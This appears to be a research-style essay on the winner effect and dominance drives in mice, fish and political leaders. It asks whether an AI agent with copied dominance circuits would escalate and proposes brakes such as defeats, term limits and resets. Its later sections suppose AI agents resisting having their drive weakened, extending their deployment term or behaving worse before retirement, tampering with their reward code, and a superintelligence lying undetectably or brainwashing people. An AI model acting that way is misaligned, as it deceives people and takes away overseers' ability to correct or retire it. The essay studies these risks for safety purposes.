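Most of these limits restrain aggressive behaviour without reducing the drive behind it. An injured or ageing male may stop fighting but remain ready to attack whenever he can, and his aggression could return if his wounds heal. It could also return if he meets weaker opponents, because fighting them would be easier and safer.

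Changes in the brain's receptors could limit the drive more directly. If repeated winning makes the reward system less sensitive, each victory should feel less rewarding, and the animal might lose interest. Or it might seek more fights to get the same reward, as people who develop tolerance to a drug may take more of it. Kudryavtseva's group favours the comparison with addiction. If that comparison holds, this adaptation would not reliably limit the drive.

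A mathematical model has none of these limits unless its author includes them. In the three rules above, only fading reduces the drive.

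## Whether an artificial agent with copied dominance circuits would escalate

Nobody has built an artificial agent with a copy of an animal's dominance circuits, so we can only reason about what one would do after a long run of wins. Its behavior would depend largely on which part of the circuits its designers copied.

### Wiring, learning rule or reward

The designers might copy an adult's finished wiring, for example through whole brain emulation, a proposed technique for scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. If the copied connections then stayed fixed, the agent would remain as domineering as the adult was when scanned, however often it won. An agent copied from a mouse after ten days of victories would be more aggressive than one copied from a mouse that had never fought, but neither agent would escalate.

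But an emulation with fixed connections could not form lasting memories, so its designers would probably let it keep learning. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Steven Byrnes warns that it would be hard to get emulations running without dangerous long-term changes in their personalities.

Designers might instead copy the rule for how wins change the circuit. In Lin's mice, the amygdala's input to the VMHvl strengthened as wins accumulated, while the extra connections within the VMHvl had disappeared by the tenth day. A designer who copied the strengthening but missed whatever limits or reverses it could accidentally build an agent whose circuit strengthens with each win and never weakens. Even a perfect copy would be hard to predict, because nobody has staged a winning streak long enough to see whether the effect levels off in mice.

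The simplest thing to copy is a reward for prevailing. If the agent earns the same number of points each time someone yields, its drive to prevail stays the same however often it wins. It would still learn which tactics work, as the agents that played Chicken did, and use them more often until the habit was fully formed.

An agent that could plan might look for more people to dominate, since each one would earn it points. But it would have this reason before its first victory, so if its control over others grew after it won, the cause would be its increasing ability or opportunity, not a winner effect.

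### Byrnes's four social rewards

Byrnes wants to know which human drives would be worth giving to a brain-like AGI. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he proposes that a single brain circuit produces both compassion and spite. The circuit has a setting that ranges from "friend" to "enemy". When someone thinks of a friend, the circuit produces a reward if the friend seems happy and a penalty if the friend seems unhappy. For an enemy, it does the opposite.

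His 2026 post divides the effects into four rewards:

- **Sympathy Reward** makes people want their friends to be happy.
- **Approval Reward** comes from the same reaction when the friend is thinking about them, and makes them want their friends to like and admire them.
- **Schadenfreude Reward** makes people want their enemies to suffer.
- **Provocation Reward** comes from an enemy's displeasure with them, and makes them want to pick fights.

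Byrnes would try to keep Sympathy and Approval Reward and leave out the other two. The simplest way would be to fix the setting so that the agent never regards anyone as an enemy. He thinks little would be lost, because an agent without spite could still stand up to a bully. It would sympathise with the victims and could work out how to help them.

The circuit relies on briefly simulating what another person feels, and his main doubt is that an agent lacking a major human emotion might do this badly. The agent might therefore need a small amount of spite, perhaps only during training.

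Leaving out Schadenfreude and Provocation Reward would not remove the desire for dominance, which Byrnes attributes to a separate "drive to feel feared". That drive would have evolved because an animal that others submit to gets first choice of food and mates without fighting. Byrnes would not copy it because he sees no use for it in making AI safe, but a designer who copied the whole hypothalamus would include it.

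### Why status may not be an innate goal

Byrnes denies that people have an innate drive for status or leadership as such. In his theory, the cortex learns its concepts from experience, so innate circuits can't be wired in advance to detect the pattern of brain activity that will come to mean "being in charge". They can respond only to simpler signals, such as signs that another person is afraid.

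In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes argues that the desire to lead comes partly from the drives to feel liked and feared. *Social drives 2* (2025) revises this by treating the drive to feel liked as one effect of Approval Reward, alongside the desires to get credit and to follow social norms. Byrnes calls the specific circuits he proposes speculative, and nobody has yet identified the nerve cells that would distinguish friends from enemies.

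If he is right, a copied dominance circuit would reward an agent for other people's fear rather than for victory itself. The reward would also depend on the agent's own arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. Opponents who could not harm the agent might cause little arousal, so easy victories might become less rewarding.

That would help the drive level off, though Byrnes does not draw this conclusion. The agent might also respond by frightening people more or seeking out stronger opponents. Some innate triggers, such as eye contact, cause arousal even when little is at stake, so the reward might never disappear.

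An agent without any drive to feel feared would still have a reason to seek control. As Byrnes points out, whoever leads gets to satisfy their own preferences, whatever those are. So if an agent took more control after a series of wins, that alone would not show that it had a dominance drive, let alone a growing one.

### Good conduct without equals

Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would restrain a powerful agent, because in people it produces pride in being honest and helpful. But people usually live among others who can catch and shame them, and a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might not. Byrnes's 2026 post explores this problem through an imagined dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

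The pessimist first argues that a superintelligence that wanted people to admire it could brainwash them, then alter their brains so that they could feel more admiration than any human can today. Its drive for prestige would then have led to complete control over other people. The pessimist's next example is Byrnes's honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody had any realistic chance of detecting, so this thought would no longer hold it back.

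The optimist replies that people also care about being the kind of person they admire. Some are guided by how they would appear to Jesus or to a cartoon character, figures whom nobody can brainwash. The pessimist answers that such pride needs regular contact with real people, and that people who are isolated or have unchecked power start to behave badly.

The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. One example can show that holding power for a long time does not always corrupt, but not how often it does. The optimist also concedes that Lee's power was not absolute, so his case can't show what happens when nobody can object.

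The optimist suggests that even if people need others to keep them honest, this need might depend on some quantity in the brain that designers could set differently in a machine, though nobody has identified one.

The optimist's better argument is based on Byrnes's own motives. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind, yet he readily annoys people by disagreeing with them when he is confident he is right. This suggests that he cares more about being honest than about avoiding disapproval. He concludes that some good motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only if they develop in the right way.

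He thinks honesty is most likely to last if it grows out of a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. He favours building an AI that wants to find the truth and share it, even when people disagree. He expects this plan to fail but thinks the alternatives he knows of are worse.

### Whether the agent should keep learning what is good

The pessimist's objection to adjusting the need for social contact is what Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose an agent learns gut reactions from a system that labels events as good or bad. If the agent keeps learning, it will eventually reach situations where the labels don't match what its designers meant. If it stops learning, its old reactions will no longer mean what they used to as the world and its own understanding change.

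Suppose an agent learns from people's approval that it should treat them well. As it gains power, people may start to praise it out of fear. If it keeps learning from their praise, it may come to feel that domineering behaviour is good. Flattery may play a similar role in hubris syndrome.

If the agent stops learning, flattery can no longer corrupt its reactions, but honest complaints can't correct them either. Stopping its learning would therefore remove one possible cause of escalation and one possible check on it. Byrnes finds both options unsatisfactory, but if forced to choose, he would mostly let the agent keep learning, as people do.

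### Does secure power make rulers better?

In 2026, Seth Herd and a writer who uses the name cousin_it debated the related question of what would happen if a superintelligence obeyed one person or a small group. They exchanged drafts for about ten rounds before publishing their statements, and still disagreed.

Herd argues that competition for power corrupts people, but that secure power would probably improve them. Past rulers were never secure, because losing power could mean torture or death for them and their families. He thinks they usually caused suffering for gain, or through incompetence and bad information, rather than for its own sake. For example, a regional Soviet official promised Khrushchev he could triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that production suffered for years.

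A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have nothing to fear, would not need anyone's labour, and could get honest advice whenever he wanted it. He could be generous while giving up almost nothing. Since Herd believes most people have more goodwill than ill will, he expects most such rulers to become better over decades or centuries. He still puts the chance of a terrible outcome at 1% to 10%, because some people are cruel even when they are safe.

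In reply, cousin_it argues that how badly rulers treat people depends mostly on how much more power they have than those people. King Leopold II treated the Belgians well, but his rule in the Congo was horrific, so his character alone can't explain the difference. A secure ruler could also impose an ideology or lose interest in ordinary people. Rulers have always wanted yes-men, and cousin_it expects them to choose an AI that flatters them.

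The example of Leopold is strong because it compares how one man treated two peoples. But he also profited from Congolese rubber, as Herd points out, so the comparison does not separate the effect of power from that of greed.

Herd's optimism depends on the ruler wanting the truth. He argues that a ruler would have to ask a superintelligence for flattery and would remember asking, but that might not stop someone who enjoys flattery. Another participant objected that people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so safety would not end competition for status.

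Herd and cousin_it would both rather not build an obedient superintelligence, or would prefer one with good values of its own. If neither happens, they disagree about whether it would be worse for many people or only a few to have obedient AI. Herd fears that giving many people AI that can invent new weapons would let the most vicious win, while cousin_it thinks wide access would help people resist those in power.

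Only part of this debate applies to an artificial agent with a dominance drive. Herd assumes a human ruler with ordinary goodwill, which a machine would have only if its designers succeeded in giving it something like Sympathy Reward. He also treats the desire for dominance as largely separate from goodwill, so he does not show that security would reduce that desire. Fear of rivals might fade once they were gone, but a drive to feel feared would still make other people's submission rewarding.

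The mouse experiments also count against a simple version of Herd's claim. The winning mice in Kudryavtseva's experiments met only beaten opponents, so they were about as secure as fighting animals can be, yet they became more aggressive. But they still met a rival every day, so the experiments don't show what happens when rivalry ends.

One of cousin_it's points applies more directly to AI, because an AI that did not need people's labour would have even less practical reason than a human ruler to treat them well.

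### The argument for a ratchet

For an agent's dominance drive to keep rising without limit, five things must be true:

1. Experience can change the drive.
2. Every win raises it, and the increases do not shrink towards zero.
3. Nothing lowers it by as much as the wins raise it.
4. The agent never runs out of contests.
5. The drive has no maximum.

Winning would strengthen an artificial agent's drive for dominance only if its designers copied or wrote a learning rule that changes the drive itself. If they copied only a fixed reward, or copied an adult's wiring and froze it, experience would not change the drive.

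The increases might shrink over time, because the dopamine burst in Lin's mice shrank with experience, and an agent that learns from surprise learns little from a win it expects. But a program can add one to a stored number after every win, even an expected one.

Machines differ most from animals in what could lower the drive for dominance. In a machine, the drive would be a stored number, which stays the same until code changes it, so it would fade only if the designers programmed it to. A copied circuit would also need a substitute for testosterone, and the designers might let that rise past any level a body could reach. If the agent had no equal opponents, defeat would not lower its drive either.

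Injury and ageing mostly limit fighting rather than the desire to fight. In *Dominance in humans*, Zeng describes models in which the best mix of fighting and yielding depends on the value of the prize, the chance of winning and the losses from fighting. In the earlier example, where a win earned 10 points and a loss took away 15, a contest was worth entering only if the chance of winning was above 60%.

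If defeat does an agent no harm, fighting is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of winning. An agent that can restore itself from a backup may be close to that position. It would then fight at every opportunity, but its drive for dominance would increase only if its learning rule responded to the extra wins.

Copying could also give a machine far more wins than any animal could have. Suppose each win raises the drive by 0.01%, and 5% of any excess over the starting level fades each day. The drive of one agent winning once a day would barely change. If 1,000 copies each won once a day and shared one drive, their wins would raise it by about 10% a day, more than fading could remove. But the designers could also undo the effect by restoring a copy saved before the wins.

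A maximum strength for the dominance drive is easy to program. An agent that can modify itself might remove that limit, but it is not obvious why it would. If it judges changes by its current goals and already wins every contest, a stronger drive would gain it little. It would have a better reason to stop people from weakening its drive, because a weaker drive would lead it to dominate less. Self-modification may therefore be more likely to lock in a high level of dominance than to keep raising it. An agent that cared more about its reward than about other people might do something else, such as changing its own code to register submission when nobody had submitted.

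The agent's drive for dominance could therefore ratchet upward, but only if it were designed in a particular way. A programmer who knew about the danger could prevent it by making the drive fade over time or capping it, provided the agent did not later remove that safeguard.

### The argument for a setpoint

Dominance-seeking might level off because of how agents learn. If the reward for winning stays the same, an agent's habits stop changing once it knows what to expect. This argument does not depend on injury, ageing or hormones, so it applies to machines as well as animals. It would fail if the agent kept finding new ways to earn the reward, or if the reward itself grew.

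Other drives might also hold dominance in check. Byrnes's optimist argues that Sympathy Reward does nothing if it is too weak and overrides every other motive if it is too strong, so there should be a range in between where it has a useful influence. Nobody knows what that range is. The same reasoning suggests that sympathy could balance a modest dominance drive, but the balance would last only if winning didn't keep strengthening the dominance drive.

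The agent's respect for social norms could weaken more gradually. Byrnes's pessimist worries that an agent which wants a certain outcome, but also wants to follow norms, might slowly change the norms until they allow that outcome. The optimist replies that an intelligent agent would notice this and could object. This reply is plausible if the agent cares about the norms themselves, but not if it cares only about appearing to follow them.

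Conventions can limit fighting too. In one model that Zeng describes, whoever reaches a resource first keeps it, and the other gives way. Animals that follow this rule avoid harmful fights and can outcompete those that always fight. But the rule works because fighting is harmful, so an agent that could not be hurt would have little reason to follow it.

One individual's dominance over another also has a limit. In a simple model that Byrnes uses to explain status, two people's shares of leading must add up to 100%, so they have a conflict if both want 60%. An agent that wins every disagreement may eventually lead 100% of the time, and the other person then has no more control to give up, even if the agent's drive is still growing.

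If an agent has a fixed reward for prevailing, its desire for control seems more likely to level off than to keep growing with each win. If it has a copied learning rule, whether the desire escalates depends on whether the designers also copied the processes that oppose the effects of winning, or built substitutes for them. In either case, the level at which the desire settles might be dangerously high. An agent whose desire for control never rose above its starting level could still end up controlling everyone if nobody was able to refuse.

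## Defeats, term limits and rotation as brakes

People can try to slow a feedback loop of dominance at several points. A defeat leaves the previous winner with less success to build on. A fixed term limits how long anyone can keep winning. Rotation moves a winner out of the position that made further wins easy, and a candid adviser corrects what the winner believes about his own success. Slowing one part of the loop can leave the other parts unchanged, so a president who leaves office on time may still want power as much as ever.

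### Whether a defeat cancels earlier wins

In many models, a defeat takes away as much as a win adds, so whether defeats stop the escalation depends on how often the winner loses. The agent described earlier has a dominance drive that grows forever if it always wins, because each win adds 8% and only 5% of the excess fades. If each defeat lowers the drive by 8%, the agent has to lose about 19% of its contests to stop its average drive from growing forever. If it loses a quarter of them, the average settles at five times the starting level. A single defeat in a long winning streak would make little difference.

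Experiments on mangrove killifish also suggest that a loss outweighs a win from the day before but doesn't erase it. In a 1999 paper also called *The winner and loser effect*, Hsu and Wolf staged two contests for each fish, about 48 and 24 hours before a test contest. The more recent result had the larger effect on the fish's chance of winning the test, but the earlier one still had some effect.

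Older victories can protect a fish from the effects of a new defeat. In Lan and Hsu's experiment, reported in *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence*, a fresh loss made fish that had lost a month earlier less likely to display first, to attack first and to win contests that ended without a fight. Among fish that had won a month earlier, a fresh loss reduced only their chance of winning without a fight. A fresh win gave these earlier winners no detectable advantage, so a new loss still affected them more than a new win did.

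It may take several defeats in a row to change how a past winner behaves. In *How does a new contest experience interact with an old one*, Huang and Hsu gave killifish contests on two successive days before a test contest. When both fish in the test had won a month earlier, two losses had more effect than the sum of their separate effects. When both had lost a month earlier, the effects added up. Huang and Hsu suggest that the earlier winners may have been better fighters, and that better fighters changed their behaviour only after losing twice. If so, an occasional defeat would do little to restrain a habitual winner, while a short losing streak might do a lot. But these fish had far fewer wins than the 10 or 20 of Lin's and Kudryavtseva's mice, so the experiments can't show how many defeats would undo a long winning streak.

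### When defeat makes an animal more aggressive

Defeat does not always restrain the loser. Male olive fruit flies that had lost twice fought longer and more fiercely than inexperienced males, and won more often, according to *Contest experience enhances aggressive behaviour in a fly*. The effect lasted at least 15 minutes. Biologists have rarely seen this response to defeat in other species.

Mojahed, Adjei and colleagues (2024), in *Acute social defeat during adolescence promotes long-lasting aggression*, found a more lasting effect in mice. They kept young males alone for four weeks. When the mice were seven to eight weeks old, in late adolescence, they put each one in the home cage of a larger, aggressive male for ten minutes. Control mice spent the time in an empty cage. A week later, every mouse met a male only three to four weeks old in an unfamiliar cage. The defeated mice spent more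 time attacking him than the controls (P = 0.023), and each bout lasted longer. Their other social behaviour did not change.

The defeat activated cells in the medial amygdala and in the VMHvl, the attack region that also changes when mice win. Mice given a drug that quietened the amygdala cells during the defeat attacked less a week later. The same laboratory had previously found that electric shocks strengthen the connection between the two regions, but it has not yet tested whether defeat does too. Victory and defeat might therefore both strengthen the VMHvl's inputs, though from different parts of the amygdala. This would be consistent with the evidence that losing also engages circuits of its own.

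The experiment doesn't show that defeat would make a habitual winner worse. The mice had no history of winning, and weeks of isolation may have made them unusually sensitive to stress. All were male, and the researchers did not know which ones were naturally dominant. The mice attacked juveniles, which is weak evidence of how they would treat an equal. A defeated animal might become more submissive towards strong opponents and harsher towards weak ones, in which case defeat would protect its rivals but not weaker animals.

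### How foragers restrain would-be leaders

In human groups, a would-be leader may have to face everyone else at once. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm studied why nomadic foragers, who hunt and gather in small bands, so often have no dominant leader. In a passage quoted in *Creating a Compassionate World*, he argues that ordinary members of a band stay equal by jointly dominating anyone who tries to dominate them, not simply because people are egalitarian by nature. Boehm called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy", as a review of his 1999 book in American Scientist explains. According to *The Inverted Pyramid* (Junk, 2011), Boehm's view is that nobody becomes the alpha male in such a band.

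Among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, whom the anthropologist Richard Lee studied in the 1960s, when a hunter brings home a large animal, the others insult the meat and complain that it was hardly worth carrying. One man told Lee that a young hunter who kills a lot of game starts to see himself as a chief and everyone else as his servants, so the others belittle his meat to cool his pride. This interrupts the feedback loop just after a success, when the hunter might otherwise gain confidence and deference.

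If milder methods fail, the group may expel or kill the offender. According to *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment*, nomadic foragers are most likely to execute men with a history of selfish aggression. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* describes Boehm's account, in which an alliance that could safely kill the strongest man in the group could kill anyone, so everybody had a reason to avoid a reputation for bullying or selfishness. Over many generations, this would have favoured less aggressive people.

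Such an alliance can form even among selfish people. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (Calmettes and Weiss, 2017) simulates individuals who want to dominate others and resent being dominated. As they become better at using language, they can gossip about their resentment and form coalitions. Beyond a certain point, a coalition of the whole population suddenly replaces the single alpha. The model shows only that early human societies could have changed in this way.

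Critics doubt how equal early human societies were. The evidence comes mainly from recent foragers, and *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (2026) cites archaeological signs of slavery on the Pacific Northwest coast. *Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics* points out that equality among men could exist alongside the severe subordination of women and brutal violence between groups. The claim that executions changed human evolution is even harder to test. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes Richard Wrangham, the claim's leading advocate, as saying that nobody can measure how common executions were in the distant past.

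The evidence that some foragers restrain would-be leaders is much stronger than the evidence for the theory about evolution. Such restraint works only if the group can overpower its strongest member, so a ruler with a loyal army doesn't have to fear his neighbours' insults.

### Owen's remedies

Owen and Davidson placed most of their immediate hope for restraining heads of government in political rules, such as the two-term limit on American presidents, and in holding leaders accountable. Jarrett (2009), in *Are British politicians suffering from hubris syndrome?*, adds that they valued humour, modesty and a willingness to listen to advisers. Medical treatment is less promising because people with the syndrome have little insight into it. Russell therefore suggests in *Psychiatry and politicians* that relatives and friends could help. Owen also proposed that a second, officially appointed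 doctor should report to the public on a leader's health, so that the leader's own doctor would not have to.

Owen calls a person who restrains a leader a "toe-holder". The term comes from Louis Howe, an adviser who bluntly told Franklin Roosevelt when his ideas were stupid. Howe died in April 1936. In February 1937 Roosevelt announced a plan to add six judges to the Supreme Court, and the Senate rejected it by 70 votes to 20, although his own party held 76 seats. Owen thinks Howe's death probably explains the misjudgement. But Roosevelt had also won re-election by a landslide between Howe's death and the announcement, so his victory could explain it just as well. Jeff Shesol argues, in a history of the dispute that Owen cites, that the plan was partly a reasoned response to a real deadlock.

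Owen believes that Clementine Churchill checked her husband's hubristic traits with a letter in 1940, which warned him that people would stop bringing him ideas if he went on being so contemptuous. He also thinks that David Lloyd George's hubris grew after Bonar Law, a senior colleague, resigned from the cabinet in 1921. In The Conversation's *Hubris, power and the correct way to topple dictators*, Owen says that his wife and an assistant of 30 years tell him when he is behaving badly.

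Owen chose these stories knowing how each career turned out, so they may overstate how well candid advice works. A fair test would also count leaders who had candid advisers and became hubristic anyway. An adviser can change a leader's beliefs but can't reduce the leader's power, so advice works only if the leader is willing to listen. Contempt for advice is a symptom of hubris syndrome, so advisers are likely to have the least influence when a country most needs them to restrain its leader.

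### What leaders do in their final term

A term limit restrains a leader whether or not they are modest, but it can weaken another restraint, because a president who can't run again has less to fear from voters. In *War and the Reelection Motive*, Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder (2013) studied 48 democracies with term limits between 1976 and 2000, using pairs of countries to examine which leaders started military disputes with the other country. Leaders in their final term were over 50% more likely to initiate a conflict than leaders who could still seek re-election. The absolute increase may be small. If a leader had a 0.2% chance of starting a dispute with a particular country in a given year, a 50% increase would raise it to 0.3%.

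Recessions also made leaders more likely to start conflicts, but only if they could run again. Zeigler and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to distract voters from the economy. If they are right, a term limit would remove this motive for conflict, although it would also weaken one restraint on it.

Final-term leaders have usually held power longer and won more elections, so a winner effect could also make them more aggressive. They tend to be older, too. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* examined more than 100,000 pairings of states between 1875 and 2002 and found that older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate military disputes. The pattern reversed in personalist regimes, where one person holds most of the power. But neither age nor a winner effect explains why recessions would stop mattering in a final term, so the loss of accountability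 to voters probably explains at least part of the result.

*Peace through Insecurity*, a 2003 study by Chiozza and Goemans, used data on all leaders between 1919 and 1992. According to Zeigler and colleagues, it found that leaders were less likely to start an international crisis when they were at greater risk of losing office. This is evidence against Herd's hope that secure power would improve rulers, though none of these leaders was as secure as a ruler with an obedient superintelligence would be.

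Final terms may be better for the rule of law at home. Carbone and Cassani compared the first and second terms of African presidents and found evidence that constitutional term limits can lead to improvements in the second, especially in how the courts function. They suggest that departing presidents think about their legacy and what will happen to them after they leave, and a leader who expects to become an ordinary citizen has a selfish reason to want fair courts.

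Comparisons between countries seem to show a much larger benefit, but they are harder to interpret. *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (Africa Center for Strategic Studies, 2024) reports a median score for political rights and civil liberties of 65 out of 100 in African countries that uphold term limits and 21 in those where leaders have evaded them. Long rule may cause repression, but repressive leaders also find it easier to remove the limits. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare each country's score before and after its leader stayed past the limit, and allow for any decline already under way.

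### Leaving a post without leaving power

Rotation also carries risks. *Changes in political administration come with increased danger of international conflict* (2021) describes research by Amanda Licht and two colleagues on what they call the "turnover trap". Foreign rivals test whether a new leader is willing to use force, and the test can escalate into a crisis. The likelihood of this depends on domestic politics and how the leader came to office.

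Moving a leader to another post may also leave his power intact. Vladimir Putin became prime minister in 2008 because he had reached the limit of two consecutive presidential terms, and he returned to the presidency in 2012. Constitutional amendments in 2020 reset his term count, which could let him stay until 2036. In Togo, a new constitution in 2024 replaced the presidential system with a parliamentary one, and President Faure Gnassingbé moved to a new post that has sweeping powers and no term limit. Grothe and Vaughan (2026), in *Overstaying Their Welcome*, call such a change of post "castling", after the chess move.

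Even a real break from power may not reduce the desire for it. Kudryavtseva's mice were more aggressive after two weeks without fights, and Orbán said "we" more often after eight years in opposition. Owen thought that George W. Bush's hubris faded in retirement, but that Tony Blair seemed as hubristic three years after leaving office as he had been as prime minister.

### Leaders who evade the limits

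In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) found that at least a third of leaders who reached the end of their permitted term tried to stay in office. Outside the world's strongest democracies, about half did. Of the leaders who tried, about two-thirds sought to amend the constitution and the rest used other legal methods; none simply ignored it.

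In a July 2026 Freedom House report, Grothe and Vaughan counted at least 36 countries whose current heads of state had changed the rules to stay in power or benefited from such a change. Over 85% of the presidents seeking to prolong their rule governed countries that Freedom House rates "Not Free". President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador used a legislature full of loyalists to abolish term limits in July 2025, and Chad's military government did the same that October. Djibouti removed its age limit for presidential candidates, which allowed Ismail Omar Guelleh to seek a sixth term. *The Threat to Latin American Term Limits* (2025) describes how opponents of term limits in Bolivia, El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua have argued in court that the limits violate human rights.

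Yoweri Museveni of Uganda shows how one extension can lead to another. When he took power in 1986, he blamed Africa's problems on "leaders who want to overstay in power". Parliament removed the two-term limit in 2005 and the presidential age limit in 2017, and he won re-election in January 2026. As with Orbán's changes to Hungary's laws, each success makes the next easier. In this case, a longer stay gives the leader more time to appoint loyal judges and officials.

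Some attempts to extend a presidency fail. In Senegal, the Constitutional Council blocked President Macky Sall from delaying the February 2024 election, after strong protests from civil society. In Indonesia, powerful members of the ruling coalition prevented President Joko Widodo from seeking a third term. In both cases, people with independent power acted together to refuse the president, much as Boehm's foragers refuse a would-be dominator. Researchers at the German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA) also found that term-limit rules in Africa and Latin America have been more stable than expected. Under authoritarian governments, however, a stable rule may not restrain the leader.

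### Chief executives who stay too long

Chief executives seldom face fixed terms, but their performance also changes with time in the job. In *How Quickly Do CEOs Become Obsolete?* (2006), Henderson, Miller and Hambrick compared the branded food industry, which changed slowly, with the fast-changing computer industry. Food companies' performance improved with the chief executive's tenure and declined only under the few who stayed longer than about 10 to 15 years. Computer companies performed best at the start of a chief executive's tenure and then steadily declined. Outdated knowledge explains this difference better than hubris does, because success could make executives overconfident in either industry.

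Malmendier and Tate found that overconfident executives spread their acquisitions evenly over their time in office, which also suggests that a term limit would not make executives less overconfident. It would still limit how many bad deals each one could make. But a company that replaces an executive loses something if the same traits also made that person effective. *The case for CEO term limits* (Mount, 2013) raises the possibility that what looks like a disorder in a leader is also what makes the leader persuasive, charming and focused.

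### Brakes for artificial agents

Designers of artificial agents could use similar brakes, as well as some that can't be used on people. Nobody has tested either kind on an agent with a copied dominance drive.

Designers could use **losses during training** to make sure that an agent is often defeated and never learns to expect submission. The losses would have to start early, because a firm habit fades slowly. In the earlier actor-critic example, the agent that threatens 95% of the time would need 15 damaging defeats in a row to fall to about 50%, even if every defeat were as unexpected as the first. Consistent with this, simulated animals that had reached the top in Leimar and Bshary's model still fought hard when they met an equal.

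An agent might also recognise that a defeat was staged and learn to yield only in training. Rachum's agents adjusted their aggression to each opponent's identity number, and some language models misbehave only when a prompt resembles their earlier training. If an agent has a copied circuit, defeat could also make it more aggressive towards anyone weaker by strengthening the input to the VMHvl, as Mojahed and colleagues' results suggest it might.

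**Fixed deployment periods** would limit how many wins an agent can accumulate. If the drive to dominate grows faster with each win, most of the increase comes late in a streak, so retiring the agent early would prevent it. But a capable agent might find ways to extend its own term, as some presidents do, or pass what it had learned to its successor. An agent that knew it was about to be retired might also behave worse, because it would no longer need people's trust. The evidence on final-term presidents makes this plausible, but an agent's motives could be quite different from a president's.

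**Resetting the learned state** would remove the effects of earlier wins all at once. It would also erase useful skills unless designers could separate them from the drive, so companies might be reluctant to do it often. A reset would not erase what others had learned about the agent. Researchers could test this in Rachum's game by resetting the top agent's network but letting it keep its identity number. The agent might soon regain its rank, because the others would have learned to yield to that number.

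Lowering the gain would reduce how much each win adds to the drive, but that is not enough if the agent can compensate by fighting more often. Designers would then also have to limit the number of contests, or make the drive fade faster when the agent fights more.

**Leaving the drive out**, as Byrnes would, should prevent the loop from starting. Unlike the other brakes, it doesn't depend on anyone continuing to restrain the agent. It could fail if designers missed part of the circuit, or if the agent learned that controlling people helped it achieve its other goals. People would then need to be able to refuse the agent, as Boehm's foragers refuse a bully, and they could do so only if together they were still stronger than it.
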